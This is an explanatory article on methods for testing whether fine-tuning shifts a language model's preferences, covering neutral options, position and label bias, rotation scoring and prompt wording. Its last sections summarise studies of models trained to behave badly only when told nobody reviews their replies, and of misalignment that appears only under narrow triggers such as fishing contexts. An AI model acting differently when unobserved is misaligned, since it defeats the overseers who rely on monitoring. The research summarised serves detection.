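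Using the same models and values throughout, the researchers first forced a choice in both the stated part and the dilemmas. The correlation between the two varied widely and was about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B. When they added "Equal Preference" and "Depends" to the stated part and ranked the values using only the other answers, it rose to about 0.7. When they also added those options to the dilemmas, it fell to around zero or below for many models.

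The rise probably occurred because many of the forced answers had expressed weak preferences or none. Neutral answers made up between 48.2% and 100% of the stated preferences, depending on the model. The collapse in correlation is harder to interpret because some models gave neutral answers to nearly all the dilemmas, and a ranking based on the few definite choices left is mostly noise. A correlation near zero may therefore mean that the two rankings disagree, or only that one of them is based on too little data.

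The UK's AI Security Institute tested whether forced choices predict what a model does in ordinary tasks. It found that the preferences of five leading models were consistent across two methods of asking. According to Zhou and Ackerman's summary in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), the models' donation advice and refusals followed those preferences, but the effects on task performance were mixed or absent.

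Zhou and Ackerman studied in more detail whether models put more effort into outcomes they prefer. They fitted utilities for seven models from choices between outcomes such as saving lives in different countries, and the utilities predicted 94.4% of new choices. They then had each model write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition, and promised in the prompt that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won. Judges who couldn't see the promise compared texts written for an outcome the model ranked high with texts written for one it ranked low. The texts for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, with a 95% interval of 48.7% to 53.6%.

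The models could write better and the judges could tell, since texts written after a plain appeal to try hard won 76.8% of the time. Finding suitable tasks took some work. *do llms have desires*, an informal account of the study, reports that such appeals made no difference on standard tests of science, mathematics and programming, where the models apparently do their best anyway. The models also responded to what the sponsor would fund if the cause was bad enough. Texts written for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of the time against texts written with no cause.

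One weakness of the experiment is that three of the four kinds of outcome compared saving some lives with saving others. A model may prefer one rescue to another and still think both are worth writing a good essay for. Even so, the experiment is a reason not to read too much into a well-fitted utility. A model that picks mustard over every rival may well recommend mustard, as the donation results suggest, but there is little reason to expect it to write better recipes to benefit a mustard museum.

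### Adding "equal" and "neither"

A shift toward mustard in a forced choice is evidence that the model now picks it over the listed rivals more often when it has to pick something. If mustard gains on several rivals and the model's preferences among those rivals haven't changed, the gain is specific to mustard. The shift doesn't show that the model would name mustard without being prompted with it, or that its preference is strong. The open questions test the first, and a second run with neutral options tests the second.

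Suppose fine-tuning raises the rate of mustard over mayonnaise from 50% to 90%. If the researcher repeats the question with "equal" as a third option, either of these results could lie behind that rise:

| Second run | Mustard | Mayonnaise | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| After, mostly indifferent | 18% | 2% | 80% |
| After, clear preference | 81% | 9% | 10% |

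In both of the later rows, the models choose mustard nine times as often as mayonnaise. If the "equal" answers split in the same ratio once that option is removed, the forced choice gives 90% for mustard in both rows, even though one of the models still answers "equal" four times out of five when that option is available.

Allowing the answer "neither" helps distinguish priming from preference. A sensible model should answer "neither" when asked whether to stir mustard or mayonnaise into coffee. If the fine-tuned model answers "mustard", the cause is probably priming. A forced choice between the two would have made that priming look like a preference.

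The neutral options belong in a second run because they cause their own problems. A model that answers "equal" to everything leaves nothing to compare, and Jee and Shaw chose forced questions to get past trained neutrality. Fine-tuning on opinionated forum posts could also make the model less likely to answer "equal" about any subject, so a control model should get the same questions. Adding an option can also change how strongly a model prefers one of the original two, as Buchanan and Foster found when they added an investment that was plainly worse than another on the menu.

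The position of the neutral option also matters. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) tested a model on ambiguous questions about social groups, with declining to judge as one of three options. Each question was asked with the options in three rotated orders. The overall rate of declining hardly depended on the order, but on 7.8% of the questions the model switched between declining and answering when only the order changed. At that rate, the model would switch on about three of 40 condiment questions, so "equal" and "neither" should appear in every position equally often.

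## Answer position and option labels

The order of the options matters for mustard and its alternatives as much as for "equal" and "neither". Position bias is a tendency to pick an option because of its place in the list, such as first, and label bias is a tendency to pick one because of its letter or number, such as A. In an ordinary list of options, the first is always labeled A, so the two biases act together.

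*PageRecall* (2026), a benchmark for answering questions from research papers, describes a typical case in which a system answered 50 four-option questions and picked A 8 times, B 8 times, C 12 times and D 22 times, although D was probably correct only about a quarter of the time. The system may have favoured the letter D or the last option, and results from a single ordering can't distinguish between these explanations.

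### Separating position from label

A researcher can separate the two by moving the letters independently of the condiments. Let d be the log-odds of choosing mustard over ketchup without either bias. Suppose that coming first adds p to mustard's log-odds and coming second subtracts p, and that the letter A adds a and the letter B subtracts a. Four menus then cover every combination:

| Menu | Log-odds of mustard | Example |
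|---|---|---|
| A: mustard, B: ketchup | d + p + a | 2.5 |
| B: mustard, A: ketchup | d + p − a | 1.5 |
| B: ketchup, A: mustard | d − p + a | −0.5 |
| A: ketchup, B: mustard | d − p − a | −1.5 |

The average of the four log-odds is d, here 0.5. The log-odds average 2 when mustard comes first and −1 when it comes second, and p is half the difference, or 1.5. They average 1 when mustard has the letter A and 0 when it has B, and a is half that difference, or 0.5. The two menus with the letters in the usual order are enough to calculate d, but they give only the sum of p and a.

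The five experiments in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models* crossed order and label in this way, and varied the framing of the question and whether the model had to justify its answer. Order and label biases both appeared in GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, and the framing and the request for a justification changed their size.

### Which bias is larger

Much of the work on this question goes back to *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), which tested 20 models on questions with right answers. Moving every right answer to A raised LLaMA 30B's accuracy on a general-knowledge test from 53.1% to 68.2%, while moving them all to D lowered it to 41.2%. GPT-3.5 did best when the right answer was C.

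To find the cause of the bias, Zheng and colleagues grouped questions by the letter of the correct answer and calculated the standard deviation of the model's accuracy across the groups. This would be close to zero for a model with no bias. For GPT-3.5, it was 5.5 percentage points with the letters in their usual order, 5.1 with the letters in random order (so B could be anywhere in the list), and 1.0 with no letters. Zheng and colleagues concluded that the bias came mainly from the letters.

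Removing the letters also changed the task, which may explain some of the improvement. GPT-3.5 had to write out the whole option, and for the open models the researchers compared the probabilities of the option texts, adjusted for length. In Llama 2 70B, however, the imbalance rose slightly without letters, from 4.1 to 4.9.

Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Selection Biases*, reached a different conclusion by counting how often a model changed its answer. In one test they reversed only the letters, so the same list ran from D to A. In another they reversed the list but kept each option's letter. On a set of science questions, PaLM 2 changed 5.0% of its answers in the first test and 14.4% in the second. Order had the larger effect in 17 of 18 comparisons for the three commercial models, which included a later version of GPT-3.5. Llama 2 showed no consistent pattern.

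The two results may be compatible. Zheng and colleagues' measure detects only a consistent lean towards certain letters, whereas Wei and colleagues counted every changed answer, including changes in opposite directions that cancel on average. GPT-3.5 could lean slightly towards the letter C and still change many answers when the options are reordered.

Later studies don't agree on one cause either. In *When the Judge Acts* (2026), a Qwen model chose among images labelled with arbitrary two-character codes instead of letters. It still picked the first image in 51.8% of calls, compared with 27.8% by chance. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) also found mostly position bias, on legal questions. But in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023), models answering survey questions favoured "A" even when its position varied. Replacing the letters on the mustard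 menus with numbers or symbols is therefore not a reliable remedy.

A researcher should also be careful about letting a model choose the order of the options when it writes multiple-choice questions. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) asked models to write such questions. Llama models tended to make A the right answer, while Qwen3 and DeepSeek models favoured B, and almost all the models used D too rarely. When the options had no letters, the models put the right answer first more often, so the letters had been weakening a position bias. Software should set the order of the options after the model has written the question.

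### The PriDe correction

Zheng and colleagues' correction, PriDe (short for "debiasing with prior estimation"), removes both biases together and doesn't need to separate them. It assumes that the probability of a letter is proportional to the product of two factors:

P(letter i) ∝ prior(i) × content(option shown at i)

The prior is how strongly the model favours that letter and its position regardless of the content. The content factor is how strongly it favours the option, wherever it stands. PriDe estimates the prior on a few questions and removes it from the rest:

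1. Take a small sample of the questions, such as 5%, and ask each one in every rotation of its options. With four options, the rotations of 1234 are 2341, 3412 and 4123.
2. For each letter, average the log-probability over the rotations. Every option has then appeared once under every letter, so the content adds the same amount to each letter's average. Applying softmax to the averages gives the prior for that question.
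3. Average these priors over the sample.
4. Ask every other question once, divide each letter's probability by its prior, and rescale the results so that they add up to one.

Suppose the prior is 80% for label A and 20% for label B, and the model gives mustard (option A) a probability of 70% and ketchup (option B) 30%. Dividing each probability by the prior for its label gives 0.875 for mustard and 1.5 for ketchup, which rescale to 37% and 63%. The model picks mustard more often only because mustard is option A.

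With four options and a 5% sample, PriDe needs an average of 1.15 prompts per question, compared with 4 for asking every question in every rotation. On a set of science questions, it reduced the imbalance between letters by 5.6 points on average over the 20 models, while full rotation reduced it by 8.6. But in Llama 2 70B, which had little imbalance on those questions to begin with, PriDe raised it from 2.3 to 5.2.

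In the mustard test, the researcher has to estimate the prior separately for the original and the fine-tuned model, since training may have changed it. The rotations in the first step are also essential. *AnyJev Technical Report* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes, as an optional extra step, a method that needs less computation and takes the prior from each label's average probability over ordinary questions. If mustard were option A on every menu, that average would include the model's preference for mustard, and the correction would remove part of the effect the test is meant to measure.

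Other remedies alter the model. Choi, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Selection Bias with Node Pruning and Auxiliary Options*, delete the parameters that contribute to the bias. This may suit someone who wants better answers, but a preference test would then measure a different model from the one fine-tuned on the forum posts.

### Position bias in newer models

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on eight newer models, moving the right answer to A, B, C and D in turn. It used about 14,000 general-knowledge questions. The table shows the difference in accuracy, in points, between the best and worst positions for six of the models. In the last two columns, the prompt included "Let's think step by step".

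| Model | Direct answer | Step by step | Step by step, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 20.8 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models have much less position bias and that models with extended reasoning are nearly immune. The evidence on reasoning looks fairly good, at least in English. The evidence on size is weaker for direct answers, where Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V4 showed more bias than Qwen3-8B, whose difference was 6.6 points. Li and colleagues always lettered the options A to D in order, so these figures combine position bias and label bias.

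The small differences are also less reassuring for a preference test than for a knowledge test, because a model that looks almost free of position bias on factual questions can still show a great deal of it on questions of taste. Suppose a question has two options, the right answer leads by 4 in log-odds, and position adds or subtracts 1. The model answers correctly 99.3% of the time when the right answer comes first and 95.3% when it comes second, a difference of 4 points. If the same model has no preference between two condiments, the same bias makes it choose mustard 73.1% of the time when mustard comes first and 26.9% when it comes second, a difference of 46 points.

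Letting the model reason before it answers would probably reduce the bias, but Kaplan's results on medical advice suggest that reasoning can also hide an effect of fine-tuning. It is safer to keep the direct answers and balance the order of the options.

### How position bias hides a shift

Most mustard tests will keep the letters in the usual order, so a single number b can stand for the combined effect of position and label. The log-odds of choosing mustard are then d + b when mustard comes first and d − b when it comes second. To convert log-odds into a probability, the researcher calculates

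P = 1 / (1 + exp(−log-odds))

Suppose b is 3, a strong bias, and fine-tuning raises d from 0 to 1:

| | Before (d = 0) | After (d = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Rate with mustard first | 95.3% | 98.2% |
| Rate with mustard second | 4.7% | 11.9% |
| Average rate | 50.0% | 55.1% |
| Average log-odds | 0 | 1 |

Without position bias, the same change in d would have raised the rate from 50% to 73.1%, a shift of 23 points. The researcher measured a shift of only 5 points, even though they asked the question in both orders. Mustard's rate is already near 100% when it comes first and near 0% when it comes second, so this change in d raises neither rate much.

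Averaging the log-odds avoids this problem because the bias cancels before the conversion to a probability:

((d + b) + (d − b)) / 2 = d

Recording only the model's most likely answer is the worst method. As in the earlier mayonnaise example, the model picks whichever answer comes first both before and after training, so the target rate stays at 50%.

If the provider returns only text, the researcher has to estimate the log-odds from the rate in each order, and these estimates are noisy at such extreme rates. With 50 replies in each order, the standard error of d for one question in the fine-tuned model would be about 0.6, and there would be a 40% chance of getting no ketchup replies when mustard comes first.

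In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, including or excluding the pairs in which position determined the model's choice changed its measured preference for a type of text by 14.5 points on average, and by as much as 42.4.

The same problem complicates a well-known result about opinion surveys. According to *GYROval*, models' answers to survey questions became close to uniformly random after researchers adjusted for order and label by averaging the answers over all possible orders. If they averaged probabilities, a model with a strong bias towards "A" would have looked nearly indifferent even if it had opinions, just as the mustard model does at 55.1%.

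### How position bias creates a shift

Fine-tuning can also change the bias. Suppose the model has no preference between mustard and ketchup, so d is 0, and the researcher always lists mustard first. If training raises b from 1 to 2, the target rate rises from 73.1% to 88.1%. This 15-point rise comes from mustard's position, and the model would have shown the same shift towards anything else listed first. If mustard had always come second, its rate would have fallen from 26.9% to 11.9%, and the forum posts would seem to have made the model like mustard less.

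Such a change is plausible because even crude edits to a model's weights can affect the bias. Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, rounded the weights of two small Qwen3 models to save memory. They measured slot skew, the share of answers that would have to move to other positions to make all four positions equally common. In the 0.6-billion-parameter model, the skew was 0.15 at the original precision and 0.53 after rounding to 4 bits. Random noise of the same size as the rounding error gave 0.15 in one draw and 0.37 in another, so the effect depended partly on chance.

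Accuracy also fell sharply in that model, so the rise in skew partly reflects general damage. Rounding affected the 1.7-billion-parameter model less, raising its skew from 0.07 to 0.12. An adapter changes a model in a different way, but it may still change b. The researcher should also load the original and fine-tuned models at the same precision, because rounding alone could produce a shift.

Asking in both orders fully solves the problem only when d is 0, because the average rate is then 50% whatever b is. Suppose the model already preferred mustard before training, with d = 1, and training reduces b from 3 to 0. The average rate rises from 55.1% to 73.1%, which could be mistaken for a stronger preference. The average log-odds stay at 1, so reporting them as well as the rate would show that the preference hasn't changed.

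A test can also measure the bias separately from any preference for an answer. *Maya a1* (2026) gave a model options with identical descriptions, so only their positions and names could influence the choice. A mustard test could include the menu "A: mustard, B: mustard" and compare the answers before and after fine-tuning. The result won't necessarily apply to ordinary menus, because in *Maya a1*, fine-tuning on shuffled options removed most of the order effects on realistic questions, but a preference for certain positions remained when the options were identical.

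### Summing log-probabilities over rotations

Minder and colleagues encountered an extreme case of this bias. Their models had at most 3 billion parameters and had learned from text annotated with reflections on a written set of principles. Each test question described a situation and four possible actions, only one of which followed the principles. When asked to answer with a letter, the models chose the first letter about 95% of the time, whichever action it stood for. Neither adding five or eight example questions nor asking for reasoning first helped.

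Counting letters would have been useless, so they read the log-probabilities instead:

1. Show the question with the four actions labelled A to D, and stop at the point where the answer would begin.
2. Read the log-probability of each letter as the next token, counting its spellings with and without a space in front.
3. Do this for all four rotations, so that each action appears once in each position.
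4. For each action, add up the log-probabilities of its letter in the four rotations. The action with the highest total is the model's choice.

Even if the model strongly favors label A in every rotation, it may favor A slightly more when A stands for an action it prefers. The totals preserve these differences.

The derivation assumes that content and position add up. Let cₒ be the score that option o gets for its content, and bⱼ the score that any option gets for standing in position j. If option o is in position j in rotation r, the log-probability of its letter is

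cₒ + bⱼ − zᵣ

where zᵣ is the softmax denominator's logarithm, which is the same for all four letters in that rotation. Over the four rotations, option o stands in each position once, so its total is

s(o) = 4cₒ + (b₁ + b₂ + b₃ + b₄) − (z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄)

The last two brackets are the same for every option, so subtracting one option's total from another's leaves only 4 times the difference in content. Zhang and colleagues prove the same result for any number of options, and point out that averaging the probabilities instead of their logarithms doesn't give this result.

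Minder and colleagues say the sum cancels the bias exactly, which is true if the assumption holds. They also tested the method on a much larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which scored 92.5% with rotation scoring and 90.8% when it wrote its answer. The similar scores are good evidence that the method doesn't distort a capable model's answers, but weaker evidence about the small models that needed the correction, because those models don't write usable answers to compare with.

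### When position and content interact

The sum no longer isolates content if the effect of a position depends on which answer is there. Suppose the model has no preference between mustard and ketchup, but coming first adds 3 to the log-odds of mustard and only 1 to the log-odds of ketchup. The log-odds of mustard are then 3 when it comes first and −1 when it comes second. They average 1, which corresponds to a rate of 73.1% for mustard, even though the model has no preference.

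With two options, the researcher could not detect the mistake from the data, because a preference of d = 1 combined with an ordinary bias of b = 2 would produce the same log-odds. If the original model had log-odds of 1 and −1, fine-tuning would have changed only the answers to menus with mustard first. The researcher should therefore report the shift for each order as well as the average. A shift that appears in only one order is weaker evidence of a preference, since an acquired preference should persist when the format changes.

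On longer menus, the options can also interact with one another. Mustard comes before ketchup in three of the four rotations of "mustard, ketchup, relish, mayonnaise". If the model tends to choose whichever of two similar sauces comes first, mustard has an advantage that rotation doesn't remove. Reversing the list before rotating it would give ketchup the advantage instead.

Such interactions between position and content appear to be common. Zhang and colleagues tested eleven models on two tasks with 20 options each. With a single order, reversing the list changed about 33% of the answers to each task. Averaging log-probabilities over all 20 rotations reduced this to 13.8% on one task and 18.3% on the other, but it would have reduced it to zero if the effects of position and content simply added up. With four options, Khan and colleagues found that averaging reduced the share of changed answers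 from 42% to 19% in the smaller Qwen3 model and from 28% to 15% in the larger. They averaged probabilities rather than log-probabilities, which may explain some of the remaining changes.

Zhang and colleagues report that rotation reduced order dependence from 18% to zero on a task with two options. This result was guaranteed, whether or not position and content interact, because a list of two has only two orders. Rotating the original list and rotating the reversed list therefore produce the same two prompts.

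They also suggest sorting the options alphabetically before rotating them, so that the result doesn't depend on the order in which someone wrote the list. This makes the test easier to reproduce, but it makes the effect of neighbouring options constant without removing it. With the four condiments above, mustard would come directly after mayonnaise on every menu except the one where mustard is first.

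### Choosing the orders

The choice of orders is a compromise between cost and balance:

| Method | Prompts per question | With four options | What it balances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffling | 1 | 1 | Everything on average over many questions, but nothing within one question |
| Original and reversed order | 2 | 2 | Which of any two options comes first, but not all positions |
| Rotations | n | 4 | All positions, but not neighbours |
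| All permutations | n × (n − 1) × … × 1 | 24 | All positions and all neighbours |

For a choice between mustard and one rival, the last three methods are identical, and two prompts per question give complete balance. With four options, reversing the list doesn't balance positions completely, because an option listed first moves to last, but one listed second moves to third and never appears at either end.

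Random shuffling is easy and works well for large sets of questions. Minder and colleagues used it for their thousands of two-option dilemmas. With 40 questions it is risky, because mustard may come first on 25 of them by chance. If b is 3 and the model has no preference, the random order alone gives the target rate a standard error of 7 points. The shift between two models has a standard error of 10 points if each model gets new random orders. Using the same shuffled menus for both models removes most of the error in the shift, provided training hasn't changed b.

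*GYROval* describes one comparison in which asking in more orders also produced higher agreement than asking for more replies in the same order, at the same cost. GPT-4 reached 62.5% agreement with varied orders and 60.9% with repetition alone, while ChatGPT reached 58.7% and 55.6%.

Rotations can be improved at no extra cost. The following four menus, known as a balanced Latin square, put every condiment in every position once, and every condiment directly follows each of the others once:

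- mustard, ketchup, mayonnaise, relish
- ketchup, relish, mustard, mayonnaise
- relish, mayonnaise, ketchup, mustard
- mayonnaise, mustard, relish, ketchup

Mustard now comes before each rival on exactly two menus. Zheng and colleagues found little difference between several sets of four orders that all balanced the positions, but they measured the imbalance between letters, which may depend little on which options are next to each other.

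If the researcher can read the log-probabilities of the option letters, each menu needs only one run of the model, so testing every permutation becomes feasible. Forty questions with four options require 960 runs, fewer than the 2,000 replies in the open-question test. With six options the number rises to 28,800, and a balanced square with six menus per question is more practical. Using log-probabilities also requires that the model still answers with a letter, which further training can make less reliable.

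Whatever the method, the target rate for each position is worth reporting alongside the average. A model that ignored the content of four-option menus would pick each position at a fixed rate, so its rates for mustard in the four positions would add up to 100%. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* used this to test whether models could recognise the right answers to legal questions without seeing the questions. One model's accuracies in the four positions added up to 142.7%, so it was responding to the content of the options. Nova Pro's added up to 108.5%, which was too close to 100% to distinguish from chance, even though the model clearly favoured some positions.

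## How the wording of the question changes the answer

Even when every menu is balanced, the result depends on how the question above the options is worded. Models often answer "Name a condiment" and "Which condiment would you pick?" differently, even though the two seem to ask the same thing.

### Naming, choosing and recommending

The best evidence for this is Parikh's study of brands, the source of the Nike and Brooks example. Parikh asked 102 models about 42 product categories in four ways:

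- "Name a running shoe brand."
- "Choose a running shoe brand."
- "Can you recommend a running shoe brand?"
- "Can you recommend a running shoe brand?", followed in the same conversation by "Which one would you pick?"

The first three also included the instruction "Reply with the name only". Each model answered these eight times per category and went through the two-turn version four times per category. In the table, the top brand is the most common answer across all the models.

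| | Name | Choose | Recommend | Recommend, then pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categories, out of 42, where the top brand differs from "name" | – | 6 | 16 | 26 |
| Answers that match the model's own usual answer to "name" | 89% | 73% | 57% | 31% |

For social networks, the top answer was Facebook, Instagram, Mastodon or Reddit, depending on the question. The models mostly changed their answers together. The top brand received 76% of the answers to the "name" question and still received 60% to 69% of the answers to the others.

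To see how much of this could be chance, Parikh split the replies to "name" into two halves. The top brand was the same in both halves for all 42 categories. Individual models' most common answers were the same in both halves 85% of the time, compared with 73% between "name" and "choose" and 57% between "name" and "recommend". Chance could therefore explain about half of the changes in individual models' answers between "name" and "choose", and about a third of those between "name" and "recommend".

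In the two-turn version, a model's usual answer to "name" appeared in 83% of its lists of recommendations. It came first in 60% of those lists, but the model picked it only 37% of the time, not much more than the 30% expected from a random draw. A model fine-tuned to prefer mustard could similarly list ketchup first every time and still pick mustard, so counting mentions, or even first mentions, would miss the preference.

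Besides using a different verb from "name", the two-turn version has the model list some candidates first and omits the instruction to reply with one name. The missing instruction doesn't explain the result, because the top brand still changed in 64% of categories when Parikh removed the instruction from "name" as well. When Parikh asked "Which running shoe brand would you pick?" on its own, with the one-name instruction, the top brand changed in only 15 categories, about as many as for "recommend". Much of the further rise to 26 may therefore come from listing candidates first rather than from the word "pick".

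Without the one-name instruction, 58% of replies to that single question named no brand, compared with 17% for the two-turn version. Parikh concludes that the single question measures refusal more than preference. It would be a poor question for the mustard test, since opinionated forum posts may make a model more willing to answer.

The difference between naming and choosing also appears outside brands. When Parikh asked for a sauce, the models most often named ketchup but chose pesto. The forum posts could therefore lead a model to start picking mustard when asked for a judgement, even though it still names ketchup. This is the opposite of the effect described earlier, where the model names mustard more often without preferring it. A researcher who only asked the model to name a condiment would miss the preference.

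### Paraphrases and new requests

Paraphrasing a request usually changes the answers less than asking for something different does. When Parikh reworded the "recommend" question in two ways for 14 of the models, the top brand changed in only 3 to 5 of 39 categories (8 to 13%). The top brand changed in 38% of categories when the request went from "name" to "recommend", but in only 14% when it went from "name" to "choose", which is hardly more than with a paraphrase. The paraphrase figure may be too high, because with 14 models a few different answers are enough to change the top brand.

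Instructions about format can matter more than a paraphrase. Dropping "Reply with the name only" changed the top brand in 7% of categories when the question used "name", 29% when it used "choose" and 31% when it used "recommend". Parikh also cites an audit of commercial assistants that search the web, in which paraphrases of one shopping request produced few of the same recommendations. These assistants may find different pages for each wording, so the audit isn't a good guide to how a model answers from memory.

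A difference between two sets of answers can depend on how the questions are worded, even when answers to paraphrases agree closely. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), models answered a political questionnaire in English, Spanish and French, first in its official wording and then in a paraphrase. Within each language, answers to the two versions correlated at 0.92 to 0.94. But GPT-3.5's position on the economic scale differed between two of the languages by 2.1 points with the official wording and by practically zero with the paraphrase. The shift in a mustard test is also a difference between two sets of answers, so it could depend on the wording too.

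Huang and colleagues asked models for travel destinations and concluded that the choice of model matters more than the wording. Each model assigned a probability to each of 300 airports. They compared these sets of probabilities using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets and 0.69 for sets with no airport in common. The divergence was 0.36 to 0.50 between Llama models of different sizes, and 0.13 to 0.33 between prompts that described different travellers or departure airports. Across five paraphrases of the prompt, measures such as the number of destinations varied by about 10% on average.

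The evidence for their conclusion is weaker than these ranges make it look. The Llama figures are averages over 20 descriptions of the traveller. For a single prompt, the divergence between Llama models was 0.17 to 0.33, about the same as the effect of changing the prompt. Huang and colleagues note that the difference between the two largest Llama models isn't clearly bigger than the largest prompt effects. Also, every prompt asked for the same thing, a list of destinations with probabilities, so the study doesn't contradict Parikh's, where the request changed.

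### The task around the question

A researcher can also keep the choice the same and change the reason for making it. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) had five models compare 15 countries on six traits, such as having "better vibes" or a higher life expectancy. The models answered each question either on its own or as part of writing a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video script.

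The study compared every pair of these five settings for each model and trait, 300 comparisons in total. The models' choices differed significantly in 37% of the comparisons; chance alone would produce about 5%. The differences were far larger than those from paraphrasing or changing the temperature. Subjective traits were the most sensitive. On these, the gap in average rank between countries of the Global North and the Global South moved by 1.9 places, compared with 0.4 on traits with a factual answer.

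All five models favoured the Global North more when asked the bare question than they did on average across all the settings. A bare choice between mustard and ketchup may also be unrepresentative, so we would include the same choice in a few ordinary tasks, such as planning a menu or writing a shopping list.

### Questions that resemble the training text

If the forum often discusses hot dogs, a question about hot dogs may get "mustard" because the model is repeating what it read. In their belief-training study, Wu and colleagues measured resemblance to the training text by calculating, for each questionnaire item, how much closer the reply for the trained belief was to that text than the other five replies were. In Llama 3.1 8B, choices of the trained belief rose by 39 points in the third of items where this difference was largest and by 15 points in the third where it was smallest. The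 average rise was 23.3 points, so the middle third must have risen by about 16. Resemblance seems to have made little difference until it was fairly strong.

They also checked for overlap more directly. Only 1.7% of the questionnaire's replies shared any five-word sequence with the training text, but 17 of its 96 situations closely resembled a situation used in training. In six models, they recalculated the shift after removing similar situations, the items with the most similar replies, or both. The strictest version kept 39 of the 60 items, and no model's shift changed by more than 2.2 points. The shift for Llama 3.1 8B rose slightly, from 23.3 to 24.4.

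This is hard to reconcile with the difference between 39 and 15 points, because leaving out the most similar third should have lowered the average to about 15. It probably didn't because Wu and colleagues removed whole items. Each item contains replies for all six beliefs, and perhaps only one of them closely resembles its training text, so removing the item also discards results in which resemblance played little part. The check is good evidence that a few familiar situations didn't produce the effect, but we treat 15 points as the more cautious estimate for unfamiliar questions.

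Wu and colleagues also tested whether the training text had to make the belief obvious. They trained adapters on the half of the sentences from which the belief was harder to guess, and the shift was 17.4 points, compared with 21.7 for the easier half. So a model may learn to prefer mustard from posts that only describe sandwiches, and finding no posts that contain "mustard is the best" wouldn't rule this out.

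### The same sentences in another format

Training text and test questions can be similar in format as well as content. Wu and colleagues put the same sentences into four kinds of training text: the model's own replies in a conversation, another person's thoughts ("Sam thought: ..."), entries in the model's own record of its thoughts, and examples on a therapy worksheet. They gave all the models the same questionnaire. The table shows the shift towards the trained belief, in points.

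| Training text | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own replies | 22.0 | 19.2 | 18.9 |
| Another person's thoughts | 16.5 | 15.6 | 15.4 |
| Own thought record | 13.8 | 12.8 | 11.9 |
| Worksheet | 11.2 | 11.6 | 11.6 |

Qwen3-8B learned the worksheet best of all the formats but shifted least after training on it, so differences in how well the models learned each format can't alone explain the differences in shift. Wu and colleagues think the effect is strongest when the model produces the reactions as its own replies. The questionnaire may also contribute, because it scored each option as the model's own reply in a conversation, the same format as the training text with the largest shift.

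A further test partly supports this second explanation. When Wu and colleagues rewrote the questionnaire to ask about Sam, the models trained on Sam's thoughts changed their answers about Sam more than their answers about themselves, while models trained on their own replies did the reverse. The effect was only 2.3 to 3.8 points, so matching the question to the training text probably explains only part of the differences in the table.

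These experiments changed the training text but kept the questions the same, so they don't measure the effect of rewording a question. They suggest that a preference can look weaker when the question has a different format from the training text. For instance, if the mustard model learned from raw forum posts, asking it in a chat for its own favourite could understate the change. A researcher could also ask it what a friend should put on a sandwich, and have it finish a post that begins "For my sandwich I always reach for the".

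The rate at which a model chooses the target answer before training should be measured separately for each question format. In six of the ten models Wu and colleagues studied, changing only the system prompt changed which belief the model chose most often before any training.

### Preferences confined to narrow situations

Questions that don't resemble the training text may miss a preference that appears only in situations like those in the text. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. They then tested for emergent misalignment with pairs of questions that differed only in whether they mentioned the sea or fish.

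The model gave no misaligned answers to "How do I make a quick buck?", but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question added "in the maritime industry". It also gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. For a third pair of questions, about inviting historical figures to dinner, the rates were 0% and 1.4%. With about 100 answers per question, a measured 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%, so that last difference could be chance.

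The contrast was much larger with other training data. When 20% of the examples were insecure computer code and the rest were ordinary chat, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the usual questions were misaligned. A system prompt that asked for answers in the form of Python code raised this to 22.3%. The average across questions rose steadily with the share of insecure code, but it hid some odd results. On a question about being granted one wish, the rate of misaligned answers rose and then fell.

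Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled comparison in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. They trained five versions of Qwen3-8B, each to behave badly in one way, such as ignoring a danger the user had mentioned, but only when the system prompt said that nobody would review the replies. They also trained a control for each version to behave well on the same prompts. Ten methods of getting a model to reveal a hidden behaviour, with 100 replies each, couldn't distinguish the five models from their controls.

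The ten methods had the models explain the behaviour, and a judge looked for admissions, so the results don't show that ordinary questions would have failed. In the mustard test, the equivalent would be asking the model whether it's biased towards mustard instead of asking it to pick a condiment. But ordinary questions would probably have failed too, since the training also taught these models to behave well with a standard system prompt or none.

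A little more fine-tuning did distinguish each model from its control. Kane and colleagues trained both on 450 blatant examples of the behaviour, changing only 5% of the weights. In all five pairs, the model that already had the behaviour showed it more strongly after this training than its control did. The same method might uncover a hidden preference for mustard, but a model that has read thousands of mustard posts might also learn to praise mustard quickly just because the words are familiar. The method doesn't reveal which situations trigger the behaviour, and Kane and colleagues haven't established how often it gives false alarms.

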